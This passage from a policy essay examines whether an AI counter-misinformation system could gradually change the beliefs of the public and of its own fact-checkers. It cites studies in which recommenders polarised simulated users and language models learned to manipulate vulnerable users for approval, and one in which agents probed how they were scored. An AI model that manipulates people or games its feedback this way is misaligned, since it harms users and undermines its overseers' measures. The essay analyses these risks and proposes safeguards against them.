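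This matters to the agency even if its model never plans ahead. When staff keep the best-scoring version each quarter, they may select one that scored well because it made its audience easier to satisfy.

In a simulated news feed, selection among copies improved accuracy sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, selection caused extra change only above about 60% accuracy, so a trial with a weak system could miss the problem. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving programs between separate audiences, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed. They had built the feed so that showing simulated users an article always increased their interest in similar ones, so we can't learn from the experiment how easily real people's interests change.

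Later simulations found similar behaviour in systems that plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a program to recommend political content. It consistently learned to polarise simulated users early, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that a long-term planner pushed simulated users' preferences towards the same point, and that a short-sighted recommender did so to a lesser degree. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

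Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. At that rate, a national survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 vulnerable users, too few to affect the average much. Capable systems may also investigate how they are measured. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

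### A field experiment on a video platform

The best evidence from real users comes from a campaign meant to help people sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran in 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos slightly higher for a randomly chosen group of users, and stopped doing so for each user after one reminder.

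In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher during the campaign week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The mix of recommended videos also changed, with more about games and fewer about current affairs, for example, although the changes were only a few percent of each category's usual share.

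Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender learned from users' reactions to the celebrities and then offered users more entertainment. This fits the evidence, since the changes outlasted the boost and were larger in categories related to celebrity content. But in almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the platform offered them. The recommendations may have improved, or the users may have changed, and the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

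The experiment supports part of premise 3, because a small, well-meant campaign changed what people did and probably what the system learned from them. A warning about a vaccine rumour could work the same way if people lingered over it and the recommender responded with more videos about vaccine scandals. However, the experiment didn't measure beliefs, and its recommender wasn't designed to reduce misinformation.

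### Judges whom the system has changed

Changing the standards of the people who judge the system would be more serious than changing the audience's viewing habits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, Bob becomes a believer and wants more. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, by Bob's original standards, but gains 100 points for each later one, by his new standards. A system that seeks the highest total score over more than two steps will therefore convert him.

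Judging everything by Bob's original standards prevents this, but would also lock in his views if he had started as a conspiracy theorist. The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose standards count and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

An agency concerned with facts has an advantage here because researchers can check a claim about vaccine deaths against medical records, while Bob's tastes have no outside standard. Premise 3 is therefore weak for claims with clear and timely evidence, even if the system has influenced most of the public. It is stronger for disputed claims, where fact-checkers rely on one another's judgments and on the same few news outlets. No experiment has tested whether a counter-influence system gradually changes how its own experts label claims.

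### Critics who resemble an influence campaign

Anyone who says five claims on the agency's list are true has to repeat them, so premise 4 is plausible wherever the system removes or hides posts. Real influence campaigns make the problem harder by copying ordinary complaints. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised American data centres. Many real Americans make the same criticisms, and a classifier trained on the fake posts might flag genuine ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so a critic might reasonably want someone else to check how it separated fake critics from real ones.

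Some influence campaigns use fake accounts to support real people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was posting criticism of the United States. If a system treated fake supporters as evidence against the person they supported, it would punish someone who might not know they were fake. A hostile state could then silence the agency's critics by using fake accounts to praise them.

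The danger is greatest when one system both judges content and decides who sees the objections to its judgments. The premise hardly applies to a service that only answers questions or a team that looks only for fake accounts.

### Why operators might keep a harmful system running

Rivals will continue to run campaigns whatever the agency does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had banned accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to the security firm Bitdefender, OpenAI judged the campaign's infrastructure more elaborate than that of earlier Russia-linked operations it had disrupted, but its immediate reach limited. Typical posts drew few views, though some Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

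An official who switched the system off during an influence campaign might be blamed for whatever followed, while no one would obviously be to blame for a slow rise in distrust. This gives officials a reason to delay, but the closest real case is a counterexample. In January 2025 Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, even though influence campaigns had not stopped.

Leaving campaigns unanswered can also do harm, which is a serious objection to excessive caution. A false rumour about polling places the day before an election could do harm that no later correction would undo. But a typical campaign may be too small to make a short pause dangerous. A channel with 20,000 followers reaches about 0.03% of a country of 60 million. The campaigns that companies catch may be less effective than the ones they miss, so the small reach of known campaigns doesn't prove that pauses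 are safe. The agency can reduce the risk by returning to an older version of its system and keeping the team that removes fake accounts.

### Independent sources and public correction

People also learn from doctors, relatives, foreign newspapers and their own experience, and they can resist a system that pushes too hard. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their preferences. In the simulations of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people who steadily clicked less returned to their original opinions, while those who never changed how they clicked drifted furthest. But resisting this way works only if people notice the drift, and it protects mistaken opinions as well as correct ones.

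Open societies can reverse bad rules, as Facebook did with its rule on the origin of COVID-19. That rule was public, and scientists could argue about the subject in places Facebook didn't control. But when distrust grows gradually, there is no published rule to repeal. The people who study such problems are also vulnerable. Allen and Rand say that the effective shutdown of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, followed conservative accusations of censorship. Public pressure can therefore correct a system's failures, but it can also remove some of the people who might notice them.

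Sceptics can also point out that bureaucracies pursue bad targets without AI. A health ministry could spend years sending out frightening leaflets because officials measured success by the number delivered. This is a good reason to use familiar remedies such as outside audits and elections. But everyone gets the same leaflet, while the models trained by Williams and Carroll behaved well with most users and badly with a few. A ministry also needs many employees to carry out a policy, and some of them may object or talk to a journalist. However, an AI system can keep a complete record of its conversations, which would give auditors with access to it much better evidence than a ministry's files.

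### How easily people could undo the harm

In the mildest case, operators correct a bad measure within a year, as Meta's engineers did with their scraping system. This is the most likely kind of failure for a system with independent audits in a country with a free press. Much of the effect on beliefs would probably fade too. Even the sleep campaign's effect on late-night use had shrunk by about three quarters after eight weeks. Some people would still suffer permanent harm, such as a patient who rejected good medical advice during that year.

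A slow loss of trust would be harder to repair. If belief in accurate health advice fell by 1 point a quarter, researchers surveying 1,000 people couldn't distinguish one quarter's fall from chance. After three years the fall would be 12 points, but an epidemic or a change of government might explain it equally well. Switching the system off would stop the messages, but people who distrusted the agency would also doubt its explanation of what went wrong. Trust can recover, as Republicans' trust in federal agencies' information did between 2024 and 2026. But Democrats' trust fell over the same period, so an agency could hardly plan such a recovery.

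In the worst outcome, the public could no longer tell that the system was wrong. The system would have to influence nearly every source people use, including the experts who check it, and keep critics from being heard for years. People would also keep encountering evidence of the error. If a vaccine had a side effect that everyone wrongly dismissed, patients would still fall ill and their doctors would see them. No known system has nearly that much reach, and this outcome seems unlikely while countries have several platforms and access to foreign news. It becomes more plausible if one system supplies the answers on most platforms, removes objections and labels the data used to judge it.

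Some precautions are a small burden compared with that outcome. In the forecasting example, people who never saw a forecast would still reject the doubtful claim 70% of the time, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal the model's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the speed and the total size of the shift a system may cause in people's preferences, relative to a baseline system. Applied to beliefs, a limit of 1 point a month and 5 points in total would force a review after five months of maximum change, even if every month had looked harmless. The operators would have to set aside a comparison group before launch, because once the system has reached everyone, nobody can measure what people would have believed without it.
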